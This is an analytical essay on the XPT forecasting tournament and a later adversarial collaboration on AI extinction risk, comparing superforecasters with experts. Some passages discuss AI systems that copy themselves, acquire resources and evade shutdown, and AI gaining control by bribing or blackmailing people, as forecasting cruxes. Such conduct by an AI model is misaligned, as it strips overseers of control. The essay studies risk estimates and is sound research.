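If superforecasters give low estimates of AI risk because they are better forecasters, they should beat the experts on questions that have already resolved. So far they haven't. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups scored almost the same overall, though the experts did better on AI benchmarks and worse on climate technology. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results.

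### How the two groups scored

The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), so participants had a reason to take the questions seriously. In the most relevant comparison, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field had nearly identical scores.

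The institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. So the questions could reveal large differences in accuracy. But XPT participants had spent four months on the tournament, so their lead over the public reflects effort and information as well as aptitude.

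Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Skill makes little difference to scores on such questions. If an event doesn't happen, a 1% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0002 and a 5% forecast gets 0.005, a tiny difference for a fivefold disagreement about the probability. Comparing forecasters with simple rules is still useful. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that most past long-range forecasting exercises can't be compared with any baseline, which makes it hard to know whether a good score came from skill or from easy questions.

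Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, much more than any difference between the groups. Combining forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 50%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.5, which average 0.26, but their average forecast of 30% scores 0.18. Errors that everyone shares do not cancel. The combined forecasts showed only weak signs of beating the no-change rule and did not beat the trend rule.

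Crowds have done better on Metaculus, a forecasting website, which analysed its own AI questions and found that its combined forecasts robustly beat naive predictions. But people on Metaculus can revise their forecasts as news arrives, whereas XPT participants had to make their forecasts for 2024 and 2025 in 2022.

The experts may have nearly tied with the superforecasters in the XPT because their knowledge of the subject made up for having less practice at forecasting. Superforecasters have outscored regular forecasters before. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports scores for combined forecasts of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters, where lower is better. But regular forecasters are volunteers who answer questions on all sorts of subjects, while the XPT's experts had spent years on the subject in question.

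### Four surprises about AI

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Three of the four results the institute highlights are scores on standard tests for language models: MATH, competition mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long passages of text. The fourth is the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to each result.

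| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio in favour of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The experts gave these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The last column shows likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly each result favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'.

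If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios and get about 65 to 1. Someone who initially found the two groups equally credible about AI progress would then be more than 98% confident in the experts. If all four results reflected a single surprise, the evidence would be only about as strong as one typical result. The geometric mean of the ratios is 2.8, which would leave the same person 74% confident.

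The results were not independent, because the same improvements in language models helped with all four. To combine their probabilities correctly, we would need the probability each group gave the MATH result, then the probability it would have given the MMLU result if it had known the MATH result, and so on. After seeing the MATH score, superforecasters would probably have given the MMLU score more than 7.2%, and experts more than 25%, but we can't work out from the four separate forecasts how much either group would have raised its probability.

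Without those numbers, the combined ratio could favour either side. Four events can't be more likely to happen together than the least likely of them is alone, so the superforecasters could have given all four a joint probability as high as 2.3%. If the experts treated the results as independent, they gave the four a joint probability of 0.2%, and the evidence would favour the superforecasters by about 11 to 1. If instead the superforecasters treated the results as independent and the experts gave the highest joint probability they could, the evidence would favour the experts by almost 2,800 to 1. Both extremes are implausible because they require the two groups to have had completely different ideas about how progress on one test relates to progress on another.

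A simple model gives a more reasonable figure. Suppose everyone agreed that each result had a 60% chance if AI progress was fast and a 5% chance if it was slow. To match their average forecasts, the superforecasters must have given fast progress about a 9% chance, and the experts about 36%. The four results together then favour the experts by about 4 to 1. The numbers are invented, but they show why treating the results as a single surprise is much more defensible than multiplying, because most of what we learn from each result is the same fact, that progress was fast.

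Forecasts of the money and research going into AI show a similar pattern. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares them with the figures that Epoch AI, a research organisation, used in a model of AI progress. Superforecasters expected spending on AI training to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year and experts from all fields expected 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91.4%. Epoch's figures are estimates rather than scored outcomes, but they suggest that both groups expected much slower growth than specialists in measuring AI progress did.

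A ratio of three or four to one is some evidence, but it concerns how fast AI improves, not how dangerous it is. The two groups already agreed fairly well that AI would become very capable this century, and disagreed more about what would happen next. A superforecaster could admit being wrong about MATH and still think extinction very unlikely. But faster progress should matter somewhat to superforecasters, because their median estimate of extinction risk more than quadrupled when the later survey asked them to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070.

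### Hydrogen and carbon capture

On climate technology, the experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters, and this time it made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million tonnes, which was too high by a factor of 32, and the experts 0.60 million, too high by a factor of 60.

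Experts may expect faster change than superforecasters do, whatever the subject. Their forecasts would then be more accurate when a technology moves quickly and less accurate when it moves slowly, even if they knew no more about AI than anyone else. Their high estimates of AI risk could come from the same tendency. This explanation fits all six results. If each result were an independent coin flip, the experts would expect faster change in all six only one time in 64.

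That calculation exaggerates the evidence, as multiplying the AI ratios did. The four AI results largely reflect one surprise, and the two climate results have a lot in common. If there are only two independent cases, the experts would be on the faster side in both by luck alone one time in four. The institute also chose these results because they were surprising, so they may not be typical of the 38.

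The comparison also uses different experts for the two sets of questions, AI specialists for AI and climate specialists for climate technology, so there may be no single person who expected fast change in both. People may instead be optimistic about whatever field they work in. Someone who thinks carbon capture will never amount to much is unlikely to spend a career on it, and people in the field hear about planned projects long before they hear that the projects are late. Their optimism would then come from selection or professional experience in each field, not from a general belief that the world changes quickly. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that participants' estimates of different risks were correlated, perhaps because some people think the world is more fragile than others do. But thinking the world is fragile is different from expecting technology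 to move fast.

A general expectation of fast change also can't explain the errors the two groups shared, since both expected too little from AI and too much from climate technology. Superforecasters overestimated carbon capture by a factor of 32, so they were not just predicting that everything would stay the same. AI forecasts are also sometimes too high. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, some forecasters expected scores of around 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best result was closer to 80%.

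The two kinds of technology also require different forecasts. Atouife (2024) describes direct air capture and electrolysis, the process that makes hydrogen from water, as young technologies that depend on policy support. Subsidies pay for early projects, companies learn to cut costs by building them, and lower costs lead to more projects. A forecaster therefore has to predict whether the engineering will work, what governments will fund, and how quickly companies will build. An AI company can improve a test score without waiting for subsidies or construction.

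This difference may make the climate results more relevant to AI risk in one respect. Superforecasters in the XPT seemed to expect society to absorb AI gradually, and forecasts of more gradual change were closer to the outcome on hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts were closer on AI benchmarks, which measure capability but not its effects. Experts may be better at predicting what AI systems will be able to do, and superforecasters at predicting how quickly the world adopts new technologies. But two questions about other technologies are very weak evidence for this.

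A clearer test would compare the same people's forecasts about AI and hydrogen. If the AI experts who expected high MATH scores also expected cheap hydrogen, it would be more plausible that they expect change in general. If their hydrogen forecasts were similar to everyone else's, something specific to AI probably explains their AI forecasts.

### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave lower estimates of long-run risk. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on questions that had resolved up to 2025, then compared the groups' median risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

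Before concluding that skill has nothing to do with the disagreement, we need to consider how well these scores measure skill. Thirty-eight questions are not many, and individuals usually answered fewer, since the organisers gave each person only a subset of the shorter-run questions. A person's score therefore depends partly on luck. Statisticians call the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people the reliability of the scores. Noise shrinks a correlation by the square root of this number:

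observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Suppose, for illustration, that the reliability is 0.4. If the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3 in magnitude, the observed correlation will be about 0.3 × √0.4, or 0.19. With 169 participants, a correlation of that size would reach statistical significance only about 70% of the time.

The participants were also unusually good forecasters, as their lead over the public suggests. This makes the effect of skill harder to see, just as the effect of height on basketball ability is hard to see among professionals. If skill varies half as much among participants as in the wider population, a correlation of 0.3 in the population would be about 0.15 among participants, and noise would reduce it further to about 0.10. The tournament would miss a correlation that small about three times out of four.

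The result does count against a very strong link. With the same assumed reliability, a true correlation of 0.7 would show up as about 0.44, and the institute would almost certainly have noticed it. So if skill at short-run questions were the main reason participants' estimates differed, the scores should probably have shown it. A modest effect is still quite possible. The groups could also have different patterns that the pooled figure doesn't show, and 30 AI experts are too few to check. In a sample that size, a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction turns up about one time in nine when there is no real relationship.

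If 38 questions measure skill with a reliability of 0.4, reaching 0.8 would take 228 comparable questions, six times as many. Better statistical methods could measure skill more reliably with the existing questions. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* analyses two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and finds that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. Its models of skill account for how long before the answer each forecast was made, since forecasting an election is easier the day before than a year ahead. These models identified good forecasters better than simpler methods did. Intelligence, measured before the forecasting began, also consistently predicted accuracy. Measures of this kind could separate people's aptitude from their 2022 beliefs about AI.

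### Predicting what other people will say

The XPT also measured intersubjective accuracy, which is how well participants predicted each other's forecasts, the skill rewarded by reciprocal scoring. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023 that higher intersubjective accuracy, unlike higher accuracy on the resolved questions, was associated with lower risk estimates.

The scored questions weaken the case that better forecasters worry less, which rested on the lower risk estimates of people with high intersubjective accuracy. If intersubjective accuracy were a good measure of forecasting ability, those people should also have done well on the resolved questions, and we would expect the accurate forecasters there to have given lower risk estimates too. The near-zero correlations show no such pattern, though noise could be hiding it for the reasons above. Intersubjective accuracy may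 also measure something other than forecasting ability, such as knowing what forecasters usually say.

Intersubjective accuracy scores depend only on what people wrote in 2022, so an AI catastrophe in 2050 would not change them. Someone who saw the danger clearly would have earned nothing extra for it, and would have lost points if they wrongly assumed that others saw it too. Participants could also converge on a shared habit. If everyone knows that superforecasters assign low probabilities to anything unprecedented, a low probability is the best prediction of their answers, whatever the real risk is.

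People tend to assume that others think as they do, which can explain part of the pattern. Suppose each person's guess of the superforecasters' median is the geometric mean of their own forecast and the actual median, 0.38%. An expert who gives extinction a 6% chance would guess 1.5%, about four times too high, while an expert who agrees with the superforecasters would guess correctly.

This explanation works less well for the superforecasters. Under the same assumption, a superforecaster at 0.024% would guess about 0.1%, which is four times too low, so people far below the median should do as badly as people far above it. But the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088%, less than a quarter of the group's median. This result would make more sense if the scores depended on errors in percentage points, since a guess of 1.5% is off by 1.1 points and a guess of 0.1% by only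 0.3. Otherwise, low estimates and good judgment may have a real connection that the 38 questions were too few to detect.

### Do tournaments select people who expect little change?

Most superforecasters earned the title in the Good Judgment Project, and the others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public website that runs a continuous geopolitical tournament. This account comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes a later panel run by the same institute. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* warns that the clear-cut questions in such tournaments do not represent messier real-world problems.

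Most of the time, countries don't collapse and leaders don't fall within a year, so short-run questions reward people who expect things to stay the same. Suppose five of 100 possible upheavals happen. Someone who gives each a 5% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.095, while someone who gives each 15% gets 0.115. Neither knows which five will happen, but the first person deserves the better score because 5% was the right base rate. Selecting forecasters by score goes wrong if the years used for selection were unusually calm. If none of the 100 upheavals happens, someone who says 1% beats someone who says 5%, even if the long-run rate is 5%.

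*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites research by Mellers and colleagues showing that superforecasters kept performing well for several years, so they weren't just lucky on a few questions. Their record is not conclusive evidence of skill, though, because a person who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen will also keep performing well until something dramatic happens.

Tournament scores barely distinguish between forecasters who disagree about very rare events. Suppose one person thinks a certain disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and another thinks it has a 0.1% chance. On a two-year question, they forecast about 2% and 0.2%. If nothing happens, their Brier scores are 0.0008 and 0.000008, a difference far too small to affect their ranking. But if they apply the same yearly rates to the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, they get 54% and 7.5%. Two people with equally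 good tournament records can therefore give very different forecasts for the century. Their records don't show which of them is right, or give any reason to think the tournament favoured the one with the lower estimate.

Samotsvety, a small team known for its results in forecasting competitions, has published much higher estimates of AI risk than the XPT superforecasters gave. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer thinking about AI and had more technical expertise. The commenter also noted that the two groups answered differently worded questions, but thought the gap was large enough to indicate a real disagreement. If that is right, forecasters with good records don't always give low estimates, and their estimates also depend on what they know about AI or how they became interested in it.

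There is very little evidence about skill over longer periods. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about political risks 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. On the subjects where expertise gave no advantage, accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead.

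According to the same research, the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Even with decades of results, one more event may therefore change rankings on rare political events considerably.

### What the 2030 questions can add

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent machines, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, which is stronger evidence than a careful reading of the four AI results so far provides, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. A "yes" would partly overlap with existing evidence, because the progress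 that surprised people in 2025 would probably have contributed to it.

Other 2030 questions are closer to the main disagreement. They cover labour force participation in OECD countries, the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services, and US spending on computer research and development. The first two may help show whether AI is changing the economy, and superforecasters expected much less change than experts did. Both measures are indirect, since labour force participation, for example, also depends on ageing populations and changes in how people study and retire.

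We will learn almost nothing about which group is right by scoring their forecasts of disaster by 2030. The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by then was 0.01%, and the AI experts' was 0.35%. If none happens, the result will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.003 to 1. Some other questions will test both groups but won't separate them much. For example, both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

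The climate questions will again cover hydrogen and carbon capture, and will add global temperature and the share of electricity from solar and wind. The results could show whether the experts were wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture or only about the timing. If hydrogen is cheap by 2030, the experts' mistake in 2024 will look more like expecting progress too soon than misunderstanding the technology.

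With a second set of results, researchers can also check whether the people who were accurate up to 2025 are accurate again. They could then replace the 0.4 assumed above with an actual estimate of the scores' reliability. The institute plans to examine whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views about existential risk. But a person who expected fast AI progress in 2022 could do well on the AI questions in both 2025 and 2030 because of that one belief, wherever it came from. Ranking people by their accuracy on the other subjects, and then comparing their forecasts about AI, would be a better test of whether aptitude explains the gap.

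## What happened when the two sides worked together

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, a group of 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk tried to find out why they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. The institute announced the results in March 2024 in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in December 2025.

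Half of the participants were sceptics: nine superforecasters and two domain experts. They had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and their written reasons had impressed the organisers or other participants. The other half, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

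Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The table shows the forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues report.

| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, start | Range, end |
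|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics (11) | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned (11) | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the start, the concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics', whereas the experts' and superforecasters' medians for extinction in the XPT differed by a factor of eight. The organisers recruited people from the two ends of the debate, so what divides them may not be what divides a typical AI expert from a typical superforecaster. Several of the concerned participants also had strong public records of accuracy on short-run questions. This is some evidence against the idea that forecasting skill leads to low estimates, though a handful of people is too few to settle the question.

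Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said governments or the public had begun to take AI more seriously, and one of them went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and regulators were starting to respond. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arose, one now thought AI was more likely to take control without causing an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

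Only the change about other species clearly looks like a response to an argument. The project had no comparison group that skipped the discussions, so we can't tell how the forecasts would have moved that spring without them. With only eleven people in a group, one or two changing their minds can also shift the median.

### Had the superforecasters absorbed the arguments?

Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion in the XPT moved neither side much, and some readers blamed the quality of the discussion. Scott Alexander questioned how well the participants knew the arguments, including the "AI experts", who he thought might have been people who make robot arms. Peter McCluskey, who took part, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He had also spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he was unprepared to explain to anyone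 else why the recent advances mattered. Damien Laird recalled in a post-mortem that team members wrote fewer and fewer comments as the tournament went on.

If these critics are right, we can learn little from the XPT about whether the two groups differ in priors or in skill, because many of the superforecasters had not yet taken in the evidence that the experts had. Rosenberg and colleagues designed the collaboration partly to test this. Before it began, they asked the sceptics to read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk recommended by Open Philanthropy staff. Most of the sceptics attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side, and the two were required to summarise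 each other's views. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the online forum when an exchange turned combative.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organisers had asked for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour up to that limit. The superforecasters' longer hours help answer the complaint, which was mainly that they hadn't engaged with the experts' case. The concerned group spent less than half as much time on the project, yet its forecasts moved more in percentage points.

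At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched fairly well. Both groups said the best sceptical arguments were that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger rests on theory. They said the best arguments for worry were the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), and commercial pressure to be careless.

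A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study noticed an exception. The concerned group's list of its own best arguments began with the claim that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left it out. The omission matters because this claim reverses the sceptics' main argument. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned were satisfied with the sceptics and three were not.

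Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that poor engagement explains the disagreement, which seems about right. It is hard to argue that these nine superforecasters had never properly encountered the case for AI risk. But the organisers picked them for giving low forecasts and defending them well, so they were probably harder to persuade than most. The critics could still be right about the other superforecasters in the XPT. Someone can also summarise an argument correctly without seeing why others find it convincing, and seeing that may take longer than eight weeks.

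Participants in adversarial collaborations in other fields don't usually switch sides either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in one whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but many came away with a more detailed view of the problem.

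### Questions that could change minds by 2030

Perhaps the two sides disagree about 2100 because they expect different things in the next few years. If so, they should agree about the risk when both assume that a particular event has happened. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast of the catastrophe. They and the organisers came up with about 250. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four. Nearly all of these questions concerned events before the end of 2030.

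For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each person's implied forecast of catastrophe if the event didn't happen, because a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts must equal the person's overall forecast. The table gives group medians for six of the cruxes. Before participants considered any of the cruxes, the two groups' median forecasts of catastrophe were 25% and 0.10%.

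| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Sceptics: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
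| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| The US economy grows by 4% a year or more on average | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |

The groups expect different, sometimes very different, things by 2030, but their estimates of the risk differ even when they assume the same event happens. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities in the first row, the median estimates of the risk are 25% and 1%.

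An event can change a forecast a lot and still be a poor crux, because it is too unlikely. The sceptics would raise their median to 1.3% if AI systems caused two separate disasters with large and growing death tolls, but they gave this only about a 0.2% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore weigh the size of each change by how likely it is, which they call the value of information. They measure it with the logarithmic score. Someone whose honest probability is p expects a score of

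p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which gets closer to zero as they become more certain.

In an example from the study, Alice gives the catastrophe a 20% chance, so she expects a score of −0.500. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show the abilities in the first row. If it does, she would raise her forecast to 28% and expect a score of −0.593. Otherwise, she would lower it to 15.7% and expect −0.435. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these scores average −0.490, so learning the answer would improve her expected score by about 0.010. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would improve it by 0.500. The crux therefore provides about 2% of the possible improvement, and it counted as one of the better questions for a concerned participant.

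By this measure, people would learn very little from the answers to most of the questions. From the most informative question, the median concerned participant would learn 5.3% of what the oracle could tell them, and the median sceptic 9.5%. The median person in either group would learn nothing from six of the questions, including the one about US growth and one about whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deployment.

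The sceptics expected only small changes in their forecasts, partly because those forecasts were already so low. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to any event that would raise it to 1%, because otherwise their conditional forecasts would average more than 0.1%.

The most informative question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, this meant alignment researchers becoming less worried, and for the sceptics, superforecasters becoming more worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said it wouldn't affect their forecast at all. One of them, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Gus, explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, and since they didn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them later. Aumann's theorem requires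 people to treat each other's opinions as evidence, which many participants openly declined to do.

In expectation, learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers would even widen the disagreement. The median pair for this question was Riley, who gave the catastrophe a 30% chance, and Claire, who gave it 0.0000001%. If the researchers become less worried, Riley drops to 15%. If they don't, which both think more likely, Riley rises to about 34% and Claire's forecast stays the same.

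Short-term expectations may still matter despite these results, because participants considered one event at a time and were never asked how several happening together would change their views. Many of these events would probably happen together, since an AI that can evade shutdown is also more likely to be able to write and release software on its own. Several moderate changes to a forecast in the same direction could add up to a large one.

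The answers also depended on what people pictured. Rosenberg and colleagues credit Alex Lawsen with suggesting that someone who thinks AI is dangerous will imagine an alarming version of an event, such as a system resisting a powerful government trying to switch it off, while someone who thinks AI is safe may imagine a case that only technically meets the criteria. If so, their differing conditional forecasts would be about different events.

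People also may not know how their own forecasts would change. The organisers asked participants the question about copying, resources and shutdown twice in almost the same words, once with ten minutes to consider it and once with an hour. The concerned group's median forecast of the risk if evaluators don't find the abilities was 12% the first time and 22.8% the second. The median concerned participant also said that mandatory testing would not change their forecast, although three people in the group had just lowered theirs because they saw signs of a serious response from governments or the public. The group's answers to a different question about regulation were more consistent with those reductions, with a median risk of 18% if the rules passed and 28% if they didn't.

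### Blake, Yael and the best crux

The best question for bringing the two sides together, shown in the first row of the table, was whether ARC Evals or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can devise strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to switch them off "in the wild". ARC Evals, now called METR, tests leading AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all. One version or the other of this question was the best crux for 49 of them.

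To find the best crux for a pair, they used what they call the value of discrimination. It measures how much less two people should expect to disagree once they know the answer, and it is negative if they should expect to disagree more. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by asking how much each person would gain in logarithmic score by adopting the other's forecast, if the other is right. The two gains add up to a simple product:

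disagreement = difference in probability × difference in log odds

The pair with the median result were Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned. Their forecasts give the following gaps.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Gap by the formula | Yael's odds divided by Blake's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.13 | 148 |
| Evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.60 | 199 |
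| They don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.92 | 123 |

The expected disagreement also depends on the probability that the evaluators will find the abilities, which Blake put at 15% and Yael at 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of their odds, which corresponds to a probability of 22.17%. The weighted average of 1.60 and 0.92 is then about 1.07, or 5.3% less than the original 1.13. Rosenberg and colleagues report 5.35%, which matches up to rounding.

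They also say that the gap would shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. They seem to have calculated this by reducing 22.7 by 5.35%, although that percentage is for the logarithmic measure. Averaging the two gaps in percentage points gives about 21.7, so the best crux for this pair narrows the gap by roughly one point.

Even this small convergence depends on whose forecast of the evaluators' findings is right. If we use Yael's 31.5% probability that they will find something, the expected disagreement stays almost exactly the same, since she can't expect her own forecast to fall. If we use Blake's 15%, the expected disagreement falls by about 10%. Most of the expected convergence comes from the possibility that the evaluators find nothing, which would surprise Yael more than Blake.

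The forecasts imply likelihood ratios, although Rosenberg and colleagues don't calculate them. If the evaluators find the abilities, Blake's odds of catastrophe rise by a factor of 1.10 and Yael's by 1.48. Their readings of the evidence therefore differ by a factor of about 1.34, while their odds before they learn the result differ by a factor of 148.

One more finding of this kind would leave most of Blake and Yael's disagreement in place. But that disagreement may not come mostly from their priors, because their starting odds already include how they read earlier evidence. If two people started with the same prior and read each of seventeen independent pieces of evidence as differently as Blake and Yael read this one, their odds would end up about 150 times apart.

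The pattern was different for other pairs, such as Flint, a sceptic who gave the catastrophe a 1.1% chance, and Riley, who gave it 30%. The finding would multiply Flint's odds by about 1.18 and Riley's by about 1.26, so they would update on it by nearly the same amount. But Flint put the chance that evaluators would find the abilities at only 1%, while Riley put it at 55%. The same crux would close an expected 23% of the gap between their forecasts, mainly because Riley's would fall if the evaluators found nothing.

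The group medians don't show concerned people reacting more strongly than sceptics to signs of danger, as Yael does. If the evaluators find the abilities, the median sceptic's forecast rises from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies the odds by about ten. The concerned group's median stays at 25%, partly because its members disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer. Others found it reassuring that evaluators could catch such abilities in time, or thought the finding would lead governments to respond more strongly.

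A positive answer might not settle much even for the people who expect to change their minds. James, a sceptic, pointed out that a model could have all three abilities only barely, and that the question doesn't require it to use them outside a test or to harm anyone. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study on LessWrong, an online forum, was unsure what the criteria meant. On one reading, they thought, one criterion would be much harder than the others for a model built for specialised hardware, since the task would take a team of human engineers. When the evaluators report, Blake and Yael may therefore disagree about whether the event has happened.

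### A century or a thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about the long run. Participants estimated the chance of at least one of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The table gives the median estimates.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
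| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median. The two groups give similar estimates of the danger over a thousand years, but the concerned group expects nearly all of it before 2100, while the sceptics expect most of it later.

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the eleven sceptics thought it would never happen.

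In follow-up calls and written comments, the sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Some important tasks may keep needing people, as has happened with self-driving cars. AI may also need advanced robots to gain control of physical resources, and robotics tends to progress more slowly than software. The sceptics also thought societies might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive, and gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that an AI could act through computer systems or through people it had bribed or blackmailed, and that human-level AI would speed up its own development.

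The forecasts suggest that the two sides disagree about the danger itself as well as its date. The wider set of outcomes combines extinction with outcomes that people would survive. The sceptics gave it a 7.6% chance before 2100 but gave an existential catastrophe only about 0.1%, so nearly all of the harm they expected this century was harm that humanity would survive. The concerned group put the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 at 12%, while the sceptics put it at 0.02%. This gap isn't just about whether a few people would survive in remote places, since the median chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years was still 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics.

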